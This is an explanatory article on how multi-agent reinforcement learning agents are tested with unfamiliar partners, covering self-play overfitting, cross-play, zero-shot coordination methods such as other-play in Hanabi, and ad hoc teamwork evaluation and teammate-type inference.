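# Social generalization, zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork: three tests of how AI agents play with strangers

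## Games with strangers: shared payoffs, conflicting payoffs and the limits of self-play

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers usually train and score these agents together, but an agent in use may meet humans or agents that other people built. A high score with its training partners is weak evidence of how well it will do with these strangers, so three research programmes test agents with partners they haven't trained with. Ad hoc teamwork dates from 2010 and zero-shot coordination from 2020, and both work mainly with games in which everyone receives the same payoff. Melting Pot, a suite of test games that appeared in 2021, measures an ability called social generalization. It covers many kinds of game but leans towards those in which the players' interests partly conflict.

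### Markov games, policies and best responses

All three programmes describe their games with the same mathematical object, the Markov game. It unfolds in steps. At each step the world is in some state, each player sees a part of that state, all players act at once, the state changes, and each player receives a reward. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, write this down for N players with a set of states S, a set of observations X and a set of actions A. Three functions connect them:

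- O(s, i) gives what player i observes in state s.
- T(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next state after the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N).
- Rᵢ(s, a) gives player i's reward, with one such function for each player.

A policy π is a rule that turns a player's own history of observations and actions into probabilities for its next action. In current work, a neural network usually computes the policy, and training sets the network's weights. A player's return is its total reward over an episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish (some researchers count later rewards for less). Player i's expected return, Jᵢ(π₁, …, π_N), depends on every player's policy, so the same agent can do very well with some players and very badly with others.

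Suppose the other players' policies stay fixed. Player i then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the policy that solves it is the best response to those co-players:

BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = arg max over πᵢ of Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except i. If player i knows only that its co-players come from some distribution, its best response is the policy with the highest average return over that distribution. As Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out, the reduction to a single-agent problem is exact for frozen co-players and breaks down while they are still learning.

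### Shared, opposed and mixed payoffs

In a common-payoff game, all players share the same reward function, so Rᵢ = R for every i. A common-payoff Markov game with partial observation is called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralized" means that each player must act using only its own observations.

The smallest examples have one step and two actions. In one, two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each can swerve to its own left or right. They pass if they choose the same side and collide if they do not. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

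| Common payoff: corridor | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The standard small example is matching pennies, where the row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ.

| Zero-sum: matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

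Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes, and the best known of them is the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs here are Garrido-Merchán's.

| Mixed-motive: prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' interests partly agree, since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But whatever the other does, defecting gives a player the higher payoff, 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. A player in a single round therefore has no need to guess what the other will do. In the corridor, neither player can gain at the other's expense, and the whole difficulty is guessing which side the other will take. Guessing also matters in some mixed-motive games, such as chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each would like the other to give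 way, because the best response is to do the opposite of the co-player. Garrido-Merchán gives a driver 7 for going straight if the other swerves and 0 if both go straight.

The payoff structure also affects how a test can be scored. When players share one reward, the test's designer can compare any result with that of the best joint policy. But if each player has a separate reward, different outcomes may be better for different players, so the designer has to decide whose reward to count.

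### How self-play works, and why it overfits

Self-play is the usual way to train agents for all of these games. A designer starts with a randomly weighted policy and uses a copy of it for every player. After the copies play many episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to higher returns more likely. Copies of the updated policy then play again, and the cycle repeats until the return stops rising. Some variants also include older versions of the policy. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. For two players with a shared payoff, the aim is to find the joint policy (π₁, π₂) with the highest J(π₁, π₂), an objective that does not include anyone outside the training run.

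This omission does little harm in two-player zero-sum games, and self-play had produced superhuman programs for chess, go and poker before 2020. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) explains that all optimal policies in such games are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents. In matching pennies, the optimal policy is to play heads and tails with equal probability, which earns 0 on average against any opponent. Real training runs fall short of the optimum, however, and this causes problems even in zero-sum games. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how self-play agents overfit to a single opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. The usual remedy is to keep a pool of past versions and train against the harder ones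 more often.

In the corridor, by contrast, suppose chance has left a policy swerving right 55 percent of the time. Against a copy of itself, swerving right earns 0.55 on average and swerving left earns 0.45. Learning therefore makes the next version swerve right more often, which increases the advantage of swerving right, until every robot in the fleet always swerves right. A second company runs the same algorithm with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance events of a run). Its policy happens to start with a slight lean to the left, so its fleet ends up always swerving left. Robots from the same fleet earn the full payoff of 1 every time they meet, but robots from different fleets crash every time.

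The example of the swerving robots comes from Treutlein and colleagues, who note that robots paired across many independent training runs would crash half the time, since two runs agree on a side about as often as they disagree. Each fleet has learned a convention, an arbitrary choice among equally good options that works only if others choose the same one. This is overfitting, much as when an image classifier memorises quirks of its training pictures. The policy fits an accident of its training run, and the training rewards could not reveal this because every partner shared the convention. Training with a pool of past versions would not help much either, because earlier versions of the right-swerving robots also tended to swerve right.

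Treutlein and colleagues' robots had a further option, which was to slow down. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, analyse an abstract common-payoff game with just this shape. With the corridor's labels added, and one number per cell because both players receive it, their payoffs are:

| | Left | Right | Slow down |
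|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Right | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Slow down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play that reaches the optimum settles on either left or right, for a return of 2. In a large population of such agents, half of the meetings return 2 and half return −2, so the average is 0. An agent that slows down gets 1 with every partner, but self-play discards this policy because 1 is less than 2.

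### Cross-play and the meaning of "zero-shot"

A self-play score cannot reveal the problem, since each fleet's score is perfect. Researchers therefore use cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together. For two joint policies π and ρ, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as the average over the two ways of mixing them:

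XP(π, ρ) = ½ [J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)]

The gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. A large gap suggests that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training runs. A small gap means that they do about as well with partners from other runs as with their own, though both scores may be poor.

Agents can score far lower with strangers than with the partners they trained with. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on sparse hints. The highest score is 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained agents in several separate runs of a leading algorithm of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with partners from other runs.

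That figure is now out of date, and later results are more mixed. Forkel and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on Hanabi with a usual setting and found averages of 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play for two players, and 24.59 and 0.31 for four. They then raised the bonus that the algorithm gives for random behaviour during training, and had the finished agents always take their most probable action. The two-player scores became 24.48 and 24.45. Roughly speaking, the bonus counteracts the small early preference that would otherwise decide which convention each group of agents learns. This does not work in every game. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

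Other work has found hardly any gap between self-play and cross-play. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) began with a policy that imitated human drivers in one city and adapted it to another by self-play, with a penalty for straying from the original policy. (Each simulated car was rewarded for reaching its own goal, so this was not strictly a common-payoff game.) When they adapted the policy from Boston to Singapore and paired cars from five independent training runs, success rates in cross-play stayed within 0.3 percentage points of those in self-play. In effect, every run had started with the same conventions, learned from the human data. Yet success fell when the surrounding cars replayed recorded human journeys and so could not react. Wang and colleagues attribute this to manoeuvres such as merging, which had come to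 depend on the other car giving way. Good cross-play results are therefore much stronger evidence of how an agent will do with strangers trained in a similar way than with other strangers.

So overfitting is a common but not inevitable result of self-play. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) likewise reports that a plain independent learner worked with new teammates about as well as one trained with a changing set of teammates, at least in the domain it studied. The older warning that self-play agents often fail to coordinate with novel partners is still accepted as a general description of cooperative tasks, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) repeats it.

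"Zero-shot" means that an agent's weights stay fixed when it meets a stranger. The agent can still react within an episode, because its policy takes the history so far as input. A robot that sees the other robot begin to move left can move left too, if it learned in training to respond this way. Treutlein and colleagues observe that in many settings good agents set up a convention during the episode.

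### Three questions about strangers

Ad hoc teamwork was the first of the three tests. In 2010 Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged researchers to build a single agent that could collaborate efficiently and robustly with previously unknown teammates. Their opening example is a group of passers-by who rush to help an injured cyclist, sharing a goal but having had no chance to plan together. The designer controls only the newcomer and has to accept the teammates as they are, including old software that nobody can change any more.

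Ten years later Hu and colleagues asked what learning rule independent designers should agree on if their agents must work together in games that nobody knows in advance. One case they had in mind was self-driving cars from different firms meeting in novel traffic situations. The designers may agree on a learning method, and the paper proposed other-play, but they may not agree on the strategies it produces. Every agent in the test comes from a designer who prepared for it to meet agents built by others.

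In 2021, Leibo and colleagues asked whether a population of agents that had learned a game among themselves would still do well when unfamiliar individuals joined it. Their example is a manufacturer of self-driving cars that cannot know in advance whether its fleet will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Their test suite includes games of pure common interest, pure competition and mixed motives, so the strangers may be partners, rivals or a mix of the two.

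The three tests involve different kinds of strangers. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent meets a teammate that cannot be changed. In zero-shot coordination, it meets a partner trained by the same method, and in social generalization, it may meet a driver with a destination of its own. The tests are easy to confuse, partly because both of the later proposals discuss cars and strangers. How well does an agent's performance on one test predict its performance on the others?

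## How zero-shot coordination works and is measured

In Hu and colleagues' version of zero-shot coordination, designers may agree on a learning rule but not on the policies it produces. The rule takes a game and returns a policy for each player. The designers have no shared names for the game's states, actions or observations, and their agents meet only once, with no time for further learning.

The ban on shared names matters because people often rely on them to coordinate. Two friends who lose each other in New York can each head for a famous landmark and hope the other picks the same one. Hu and colleagues excluded cues of this kind, so their agents have to coordinate using only the structure of the game, meaning its payoffs, its dynamics and what each player can see.

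### The lever game

Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. If the levers are unlabeled and each gives a reward of 1.0, the players can't tell them apart, so they can only choose at random and earn 0.1 on average. Now suppose one lever gives 0.9 and the other nine still give 1.0.

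Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, since two copies of the same policy can both pull it and earn the full 1.0. Which one depends on the random seed, so two agents from separate runs pull the same lever only one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. Self-play never chooses the 0.9 lever, but it is the only lever that two strangers can both identify from the payoffs. If both pull it, they earn 0.9 every time.

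The odd lever would be the best choice for strangers even if it paid only 0.2, because each of the other nine has an expected payoff of 1/9.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues proposed a learning rule, other-play, that finds the 0.9 lever without anyone pointing it out. It relies on the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game itself unchanged. If T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after joint action a, then φ must satisfy:

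- T(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = T(s′ | s, a)
- R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)
- O(φ(s), i) = φ(O(s, i)) for every player i

If a robot is in a square room with its goal in the centre, mirroring the room from left to right and swapping the commands "left" and "right" is a symmetry, because the task stays the same. In the lever game, the symmetries are the 362,880 ways of shuffling the nine 1.0 levers among themselves, all of which leave the 0.9 lever in place.

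A symmetry also turns one policy into another. The policy φ(π) behaves in the relabelled game as π behaves in the original, so it earns just as much with its own matching partner. Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-play changes the partner:

π* = arg max over π of E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ], with φ drawn uniformly from the set of symmetries Φ

The agent thus trains for a partner that follows the same strategy but may have settled the arbitrary choices differently. If the agent always pulls one particular 1.0 lever, its partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine 1.0 levers, so the expected reward is 1/9. Other-play selects the 0.9 lever because its expected reward is 0.9.

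Other-play requires only a small change to self-play. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random relabelling for each player and applies it to that player's observations and actions. In Hanabi, the symmetries are permutations of the card colours, so a card that one player sees as red may look blue to the other. Any private code that depends on a particular colour then stops earning points, and the learning algorithm drops it. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, so designers can add other-play to almost any self-play method.

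Hu and colleagues also argued that other-play was the best rule the designers could agree on. Without labels, a rule has no basis for choosing a policy π over its relabelled version φ(π), so each designer in effect draws at random from all the relabelled versions of a policy. Two policies drawn this way earn, on average, exactly the other-play value of the original policy. Maximising this value therefore gives the designers the most they can get, and no designer gains by being the only one to switch rules. The paper calls this a meta-equilibrium, an equilibrium between learning rules instead of moves.

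### The 2020 Hanabi experiment

Hanabi was a much harder test. The players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from one to five. Three misplaced cards end the game. A player can give a hint that identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. Hints are limited, so skilled players use them to convey extra meaning. Hu and colleagues trained two versions of the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a leading self-play algorithm of the time, each with and without other-play. One was standard SAD, and the other added an auxiliary task in which the network learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable.

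For each of the four methods they trained 12 models, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. They then paired the models within each method and had every pair play 10,000 games. These were the average scores out of 25:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

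Other-play barely lowered self-play scores and raised cross-play scores a great deal. But the auxiliary task alone, which involves no symmetries, raised cross-play scores more than other-play alone did, so colour codes can't have been the only problem. One of the other-play agents had learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours cannot prevent this code, because its meaning doesn't depend on which colour the player names.

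The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45 percent of the other-play games and 85 percent of the self-play games. On the 20 decks that both agents played, the other-play agent scored higher on 15, the same on two and lower on three.

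In this small, preliminary test, the self-play agent did badly with people, even though it had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed.

### When other-play has several answers

A year later, Treutlein and colleagues formalized the "no labels" condition as the label-free coordination problem. Each designer trains a joint policy on a randomly relabeled copy of the game and keeps only one agent from it. These agents then play the original game together, with their actions translated back. A solution is a learning algorithm that earns the highest average return when every designer uses it.

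Treutlein and colleagues used this statement of the problem to check the claim that other-play is optimal, and found that it depends on an assumption that the other-play objective has a single best policy, or at least that all the best ones are compatible. This assumption fails in some games. Suppose two players must choose the same lever from two equivalent ones, and they play twice. If they match by luck the first time, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching, but a player who repeats will fail with one who switches. Two designers can therefore both apply other-play correctly and still produce agents that fail together. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may explain why SAD with other-play scores over eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi, a gap that might otherwise be attributed to insufficient training.

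Treutlein and colleagues' solution is to give every designer the same tie-breaker. Each designer trains several other-play policies (up to 32 in their experiments), scores each with a common function and keeps the one with the highest score. The function is a neural network with random weights, which a shared seed makes identical for everyone. Before a record of play goes into the network, the program replaces each label with a number giving its order of appearance, so the score doesn't depend on the designer's choice of labels. They proved that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal for the label-free problem. In two toy games, it also came close to the best possible cross-play return.

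They then rejected it as an answer to zero-shot coordination. A random network ranks policies arbitrarily, so designers who share the same network have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which the problem was meant to exclude.

Their second toy game raises a further difficulty. In each of the first two rounds, two players gain 1 if they match on either of two good levers and lose 1 otherwise. In a third round, only the first player's choice counts, which doesn't affect the earlier rounds but makes the two players distinguishable. After a mismatch in round one, the players are sure to match in round two if exactly one of them switches, so the best other-play policies assign the switch to one particular player. But the game gives no reason to choose one player over the other, and Treutlein and colleagues think that sensible strangers would both choose at random again. No tie-breaker can select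 that policy, because tie-breakers choose only among the policies that score best under the label-free objective, and random choice scores lower.

They concluded that the definition itself was flawed and proposed another. Under the new one, designers can agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but cannot share implementation details such as random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes a separate implementation and trains an agent on a randomly sampled game. The paper admits that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, so the new definition, unlike the old one, has no straightforward formal version.

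Most researchers went on testing a single program with different seeds. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this shortcut is misleading. They built 22 versions of other-play for the cooperative game Yokai by varying details such as the network type, the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights, and trained each version with eight seeds. They discarded the 11 versions that played poorly even in self-play. Agents from the remaining versions averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the shortcut looks reasonable for this method in this game. But one team made every version by changing known options in one base algorithm, so the variation was mild. Programs written by separate teams from the same description might differ more.

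### Learned symmetries and high-entropy training

Other-play also needs someone to supply the list of symmetries, and it misses conventions that differ by more than a change of labels. Suppose two routes through different rooms lead to the same total reward. Swapping them is not an exact symmetry of the game, so other-play does not account for it, but two strangers can still fail to coordinate because they expect each other on different routes.

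In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) address both problems by learning the relabellings. They first train a pool of self-play policies. They then fix a swap of two actions and train a network to alter the observations so that the transformed policies still score well. The transformations that best preserve the score replace exact symmetries in the other-play objective. In two-player Hanabi, agents that each learned their own set of 11 transformations averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents using other-play with all 120 colour permutations and 4.02 for plain self-play agents.

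Their result in OvercookedV2, a cooking game in which players lack some of the information they need, is less impressive than its headline suggests. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81, so the gap between the two shrank mainly because the agents became far worse with their own training partners.

Forkel and colleagues achieved the highest two-player Hanabi scores of 2025 with a simpler method, adding a larger bonus for random behaviour to ordinary self-play. Their best version scored 24.46 in cross-play, against the previous record of 24.30. With three, four and five players, cross-play scores were 24.55, 24.30 and 23.59. The method doesn't require a list of the game's symmetries. They also proved a result that explains why it can work. In an idealised setting, where training follows the exact gradient and the policy is a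 plain table of probabilities, a large enough bonus makes every starting point lead to the same policy, which respects all the game's symmetries.

The policy that everyone reaches may still be bad, as a small signalling game from the same paper illustrates. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can signal "on" or "off" to Bob without losing any reward, give up some reward to show him the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can guess the pet, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or end the game for a reward of 1.

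Self-play pairs agree on a code for the free signal and score 10, but a pair with opposite codes scores −10. If showing the pet deducts 3 points, strangers can safely score 7, and training with a high bonus finds this solution. If it deducts 8, strangers still do best by showing the pet and scoring 2, but the trained Alice ends the game for 1. During training, Bob behaves too randomly for her to rely on a correct answer, so showing the pet never looks worth the 8 points.

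Comparing methods across papers is also risky. The plain self-play baseline scored 4.02 in Muglich and colleagues' experiment and 15.45 at the low bonus setting in Forkel and colleagues', although both used the same general algorithm. A specialised method may look strong partly because the baseline it was compared with used an unhelpful setting.

### Reasoning in levels

K-level reasoning comes from the study of how people play unfamiliar games. A level-0 agent acts at random, a level-1 agent learns the best response to level 0, a level-2 agent learns the best response to level 1, and so on. Every designer starts from the same random agent, so researchers hope that separate designers will arrive at the same policy at each level.

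Hu and colleagues tried k-level training in Hanabi in 2020 and did not get high cross-play scores. The lever game illustrates the difficulty. Against a partner that pulls all ten levers at random, each 1.0 lever earns 0.1 on average and the odd one earns 0.09. The level-1 agent therefore picks one of the nine better levers arbitrarily, and higher levels copy its choice. K-level training later brought large gains in Hanabi, according to Forkel and colleagues, so a failure in the lever game doesn't rule out success in a richer game.

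Off-belief learning, which several of the other-play researchers introduced in 2021, applies a related idea to how agents interpret hints. At the first level, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. A hint then conveys only its literal content, so agents can't use secret codes. At the next level, the agent assumes that a first-level player made the past moves, which lets it infer a little more from them. Forkel and colleagues' version of the method scored 24.30 in two-player cross-play at its sixth level.

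### Training with many partners

A large family of methods trains the agent with many partners instead of relying on symmetries. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) describes the usual two stages. The designer first trains a varied pool of partners, then trains one agent as a best response to the whole pool. Fictitious co-play, a standard example, fills the pool with self-play agents trained from different random seeds. It also adds copies saved early and midway through training, so the pool includes weak partners as well as skilled ones.

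An agent trained as the single best response to a large pool of partners can learn a compromise policy. Ni and colleagues studied this in a 16-round signalling game where each partner has its own code for four numbers. An agent that works out the code early can benefit from it for the rest of the game. But as they enlarged the pool, the single agent increasingly used a fixed policy that worked acceptably with most partners. Their alternative groups partners by how well they play with one another, trains a specialist for each group, and has the agent infer during play which specialist to use. In Overcooked, the cooking game from which OvercookedV2 derives, this method beat the single best response, and its lead grew with pool size.

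*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the pool of partners by penalising them for entering chosen states of the game, so that each has to find another way to do the job. One of its tests puts four agents in the centre of a five-by-five grid and asks each to reach a different one of four destinations. There are 24 ways to divide the destinations, and each self-play run settles on its own. Plain self-play agents scored 990.0 with the partners they trained with and 77.4 in cross-play. Fictitious co-play, the best of the earlier methods in the comparison, scored 236.3 in cross-play, and state blocking scored 957.2. The grid favours state blocking because its conventions are little more than routes, and blocking a state changes a route directly.

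*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) deals with partners that move out of sight. A generative model learns from recordings of play and produces new partners for training. The agent also continually estimates where its hidden partner is and what that partner will do next. The researchers tested the agent in a cooking game with a restricted view, alongside 12 partners it had not met in training. Its average score in an open kitchen was 249.0, against 165.5 for the next best method. In a layout that forces the two players to pass items to each other, the scores were 25.4 and 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

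These last scores measure something different from what Hu and colleagues set out to measure. Ni and colleagues distinguish cross-play between runs of one algorithm from cross-play between different algorithms, and Yang and colleagues' 12 partners came from outside the method under test. A good result with such partners is evidence that an agent can work with varied partners, which is closer to ad hoc teamwork, but it does not establish that two designers using the same method would produce compatible agents.

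### Tests with people and human-like agents

Hu and colleagues treated cross-play as an easy first check, because agents that couldn't play with other runs of their own method were unlikely to play well with people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up a more direct test for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from a Hanabi website and trained networks to imitate the human moves. Imitation alone was unreliable in unfamiliar positions, so they improved the networks through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the human style.

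The resulting "human proxies" stay on the researchers' server, and each entrant gets 1,000 games with them. Entrants may train on a small public sample of human games, 1,858 of them for two players. The first two-player results were:

| Agent playing with the human proxies | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxies themselves | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning (level 4) | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation of the public games | 19.41 | 20 |
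| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation of the public games alone | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning came first among the entrants and used no human data. Forkel and colleagues report that its original level-4 agents had scored 23.76 in cross-play with one another, so they lost less than three points with human-like partners. Other-play did much worse on average, but its median of 19 suggests that some games went well and others failed badly. In this challenge, a third mistake reduces the score to zero. The 2020 test let people keep the points they had made, so its 15.75 is not comparable with the 13.91 here.

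The proxies represent players on the website, who follow a shared family of conventions. Someone who plays with relatives at home may know none of them. Dizdarević and colleagues checked that the proxies predict human moves and give hints roughly as often as people do, but they leave direct play between people and the proxies to future work.

Human experts also find it hard to play with strangers. In a 2022 experiment, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* compared two agents trained with human data against experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The organisers gave everyone random user names and delayed the agents' moves to make it hard to tell who was a machine. Both agents outscored the experts when paired with a range of unfamiliar players. The agents tended to do better with non-experts, while the experts had a clear lead with other experts,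 though each group contained few games. Many experienced players normally play with people they know and refine their strategies together afterwards, so the experts too were probably relying on conventions that strangers did not share.

More recent studies with people mostly compare agents with one another. Yang and colleagues asked 66 participants to play their cooking game with three agents in random order. Participants scored highest with the agent that estimates its partner's position, and ranked it first most often. The other two agents also learned from generated partners, so the study supports estimating the partner's position more than it supports learning from generated partners in general.

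Few studies test whether agents rank the same with people as they do in cross-play, as *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out. The paper describes a planned study in which 100 people will play a game alone and then with four types of agent. The researchers will compare the agents' ranking with people to their ranking in cross-play.

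## How ad hoc teamwork works and is measured

Unlike zero-shot coordination, ad hoc teamwork does not assume that anyone prepared the other agents to meet strangers. Stone and colleagues limited their challenge to tasks to which the agents "are all individually capable of contributing". They also proposed a procedure for deciding which of two agents is the better newcomer.

### The 2010 evaluation procedure

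The procedure compares two candidates, a₀ and a₁. It needs a domain D of tasks, a pool A of possible teammates, and a score s(B, d) that measures how well a team B performs a task d. In robot soccer, for example, each task could be a match against a particular opponent. The tester sets both candidates' totals to zero and then repeats five steps:

1. Draw a task d from D.
2. Draw a team B of at least two agents from A whose expected score on d reaches a fixed minimum, s_min.
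3. Remove one member of B at random.
4. Put a₀ in the empty place, let the team perform the task, and add the team's score to a₀'s total.
5. Do the same with a₁ in the same place, and add that score to a₁'s total.

The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc team player, but only for this domain and this pool. If the tester removes the goalkeeper from a soccer team, a candidate that always plays as a forward leaves the goal open, even if it shoots well. Stone and colleagues expect a good newcomer to notice that the goalkeeper is missing and take that position.

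The pool must meet a competence condition. For every agent a in A and every task d in D, some team B drawn from A must include a and have an expected score of at least s_min. A slow or clumsy agent can therefore be in the pool if some team succeeds with it on each task. The tester also knows from steps 2 and 3 that the empty place can be filled, because the team reached the minimum with the removed member.

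The procedure tests a single agent, although every score belongs to a team. Two candidates take turns filling the same place on a team, with the same tasks and teammates, so over many repetitions any difference between their total scores comes from the candidates themselves. The candidates know the domain and the pool of possible teammates, but not which teammates they will get. The pool can be infinite, described only by limits such as a top speed of two metres per second.

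Current tests usually report an agent's average return over a set of teammates it did not meet in training. This average is hard to interpret because a low score may be due to a weak teammate. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, therefore divides each return by the return a best response would earn with the same teammate. An agent that earns 40 where the best response earns 50 scores 0.8, and one that earns 60 where the best response earns 120 scores 0.5.

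The best response is usually an estimate too, found by training an agent with that one teammate. In the *JaxAHT* experiments, agents trained with many teammates sometimes scored higher than these estimates, which were meant to be upper limits, so the researchers raised them. A normalised score near 1 may therefore overstate how close an agent is to the best possible play.

### No prior coordination, no control, a common objective

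Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, set out three assumptions that define the problem.

In ad hoc teamwork, the agent has no prior coordination with its teammates, meaning it can't agree on roles or train with them beforehand. It may still know something about them, for instance from an expert who has worked with them. The teammates may already know one another.

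The agent can't change its teammates' policies, their communication protocols or the properties of the environment. It can influence its teammates only through the way they already react. Stone and colleagues describe a knowledgeable "teacher" and a simple "learner" that take turns at a slot machine with several arms. The teacher tries to maximize their combined payout. The learner has no information that it is part of a team, and always pulls the arm with the best average so far. The teacher can't reprogram the learner, but it can pull an arm to let the learner see the result.

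Suppose the teacher's best arm always yields 10 and the learner can't use it. One of the learner's two arms always yields 5, and the other yields 4 or 12 with equal chance, an average of 8. The learner has tried each once and seen 5 and 4, so it will keep choosing the arm that yields 5. If the teacher pulls the variable arm instead of its best arm, it gives up 2 on average. But half the time the variable arm yields 12, which raises the learner's observed average for that arm to 8 and makes the learner switch. Switching adds about 3 per turn, so the demonstration increases the expected total reward if enough turns remain.

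**Collaboration.** All the agents share an objective, but teammates may also have individual objectives, "or even completely different rewards", as long as these don't conflict with the common task. In Mirsky and colleagues' soccer example, all the players are trying to win, but forwards earn bonuses for goals and midfielders for assists. A forward may therefore dribble when a pass looks better for the team.

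This is looser than the 2010 challenge, whose opening example had perfectly aligned goals. Elsewhere the survey is looser still, allowing individual goals that are not "purely adversarial" to the shared one. A goal can partly conflict with the team's objective without being purely adversarial, so the two wordings leave the boundary unclear. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case in which all rewards are identical. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), which studies teammates with different goals, says that in practice most researchers have varied only the teammates' style of play.

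### Inferring a teammate's type

The traditional method assumes that the teammate belongs to one of several known types. A type is a complete rule of behaviour, such as a program that takes the history of play and returns a probability for each possible next action. Experts can write the types, or a learning algorithm can extract them from recorded games. The agent starts with a prior probability for each type and updates these probabilities as it watches the teammate act.

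Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, analyse this method in detail. For a type θ and a history of play H, Bayes' rule gives:

Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) P(θ) / Σ over θ′ of L(H | θ′) P(θ′)

P(θ) is the prior probability of the type. In the standard version, the likelihood L(H | θ) is the product of the probabilities the type assigned to each action the teammate took.

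Suppose a robot repeatedly meets the same stranger in a corridor. The stranger is either type A, which goes left with probability 0.9, or type B, which goes left with probability 0.3, and the robot initially considers both equally likely. If the stranger goes left once, the probability of type A rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If the stranger goes left again, the likelihood of both moves is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for type A and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for type B, so the probability of type A rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.9. A move to the right would then lower it to about 0.56, because type A goes right only one time in ten.

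To choose an action a, the agent averages over the types and over the actions b that each type might take:

E(a) = Σ over θ of Pr(θ | H) × Σ over b of π(b | H, θ) × Q(a, b)

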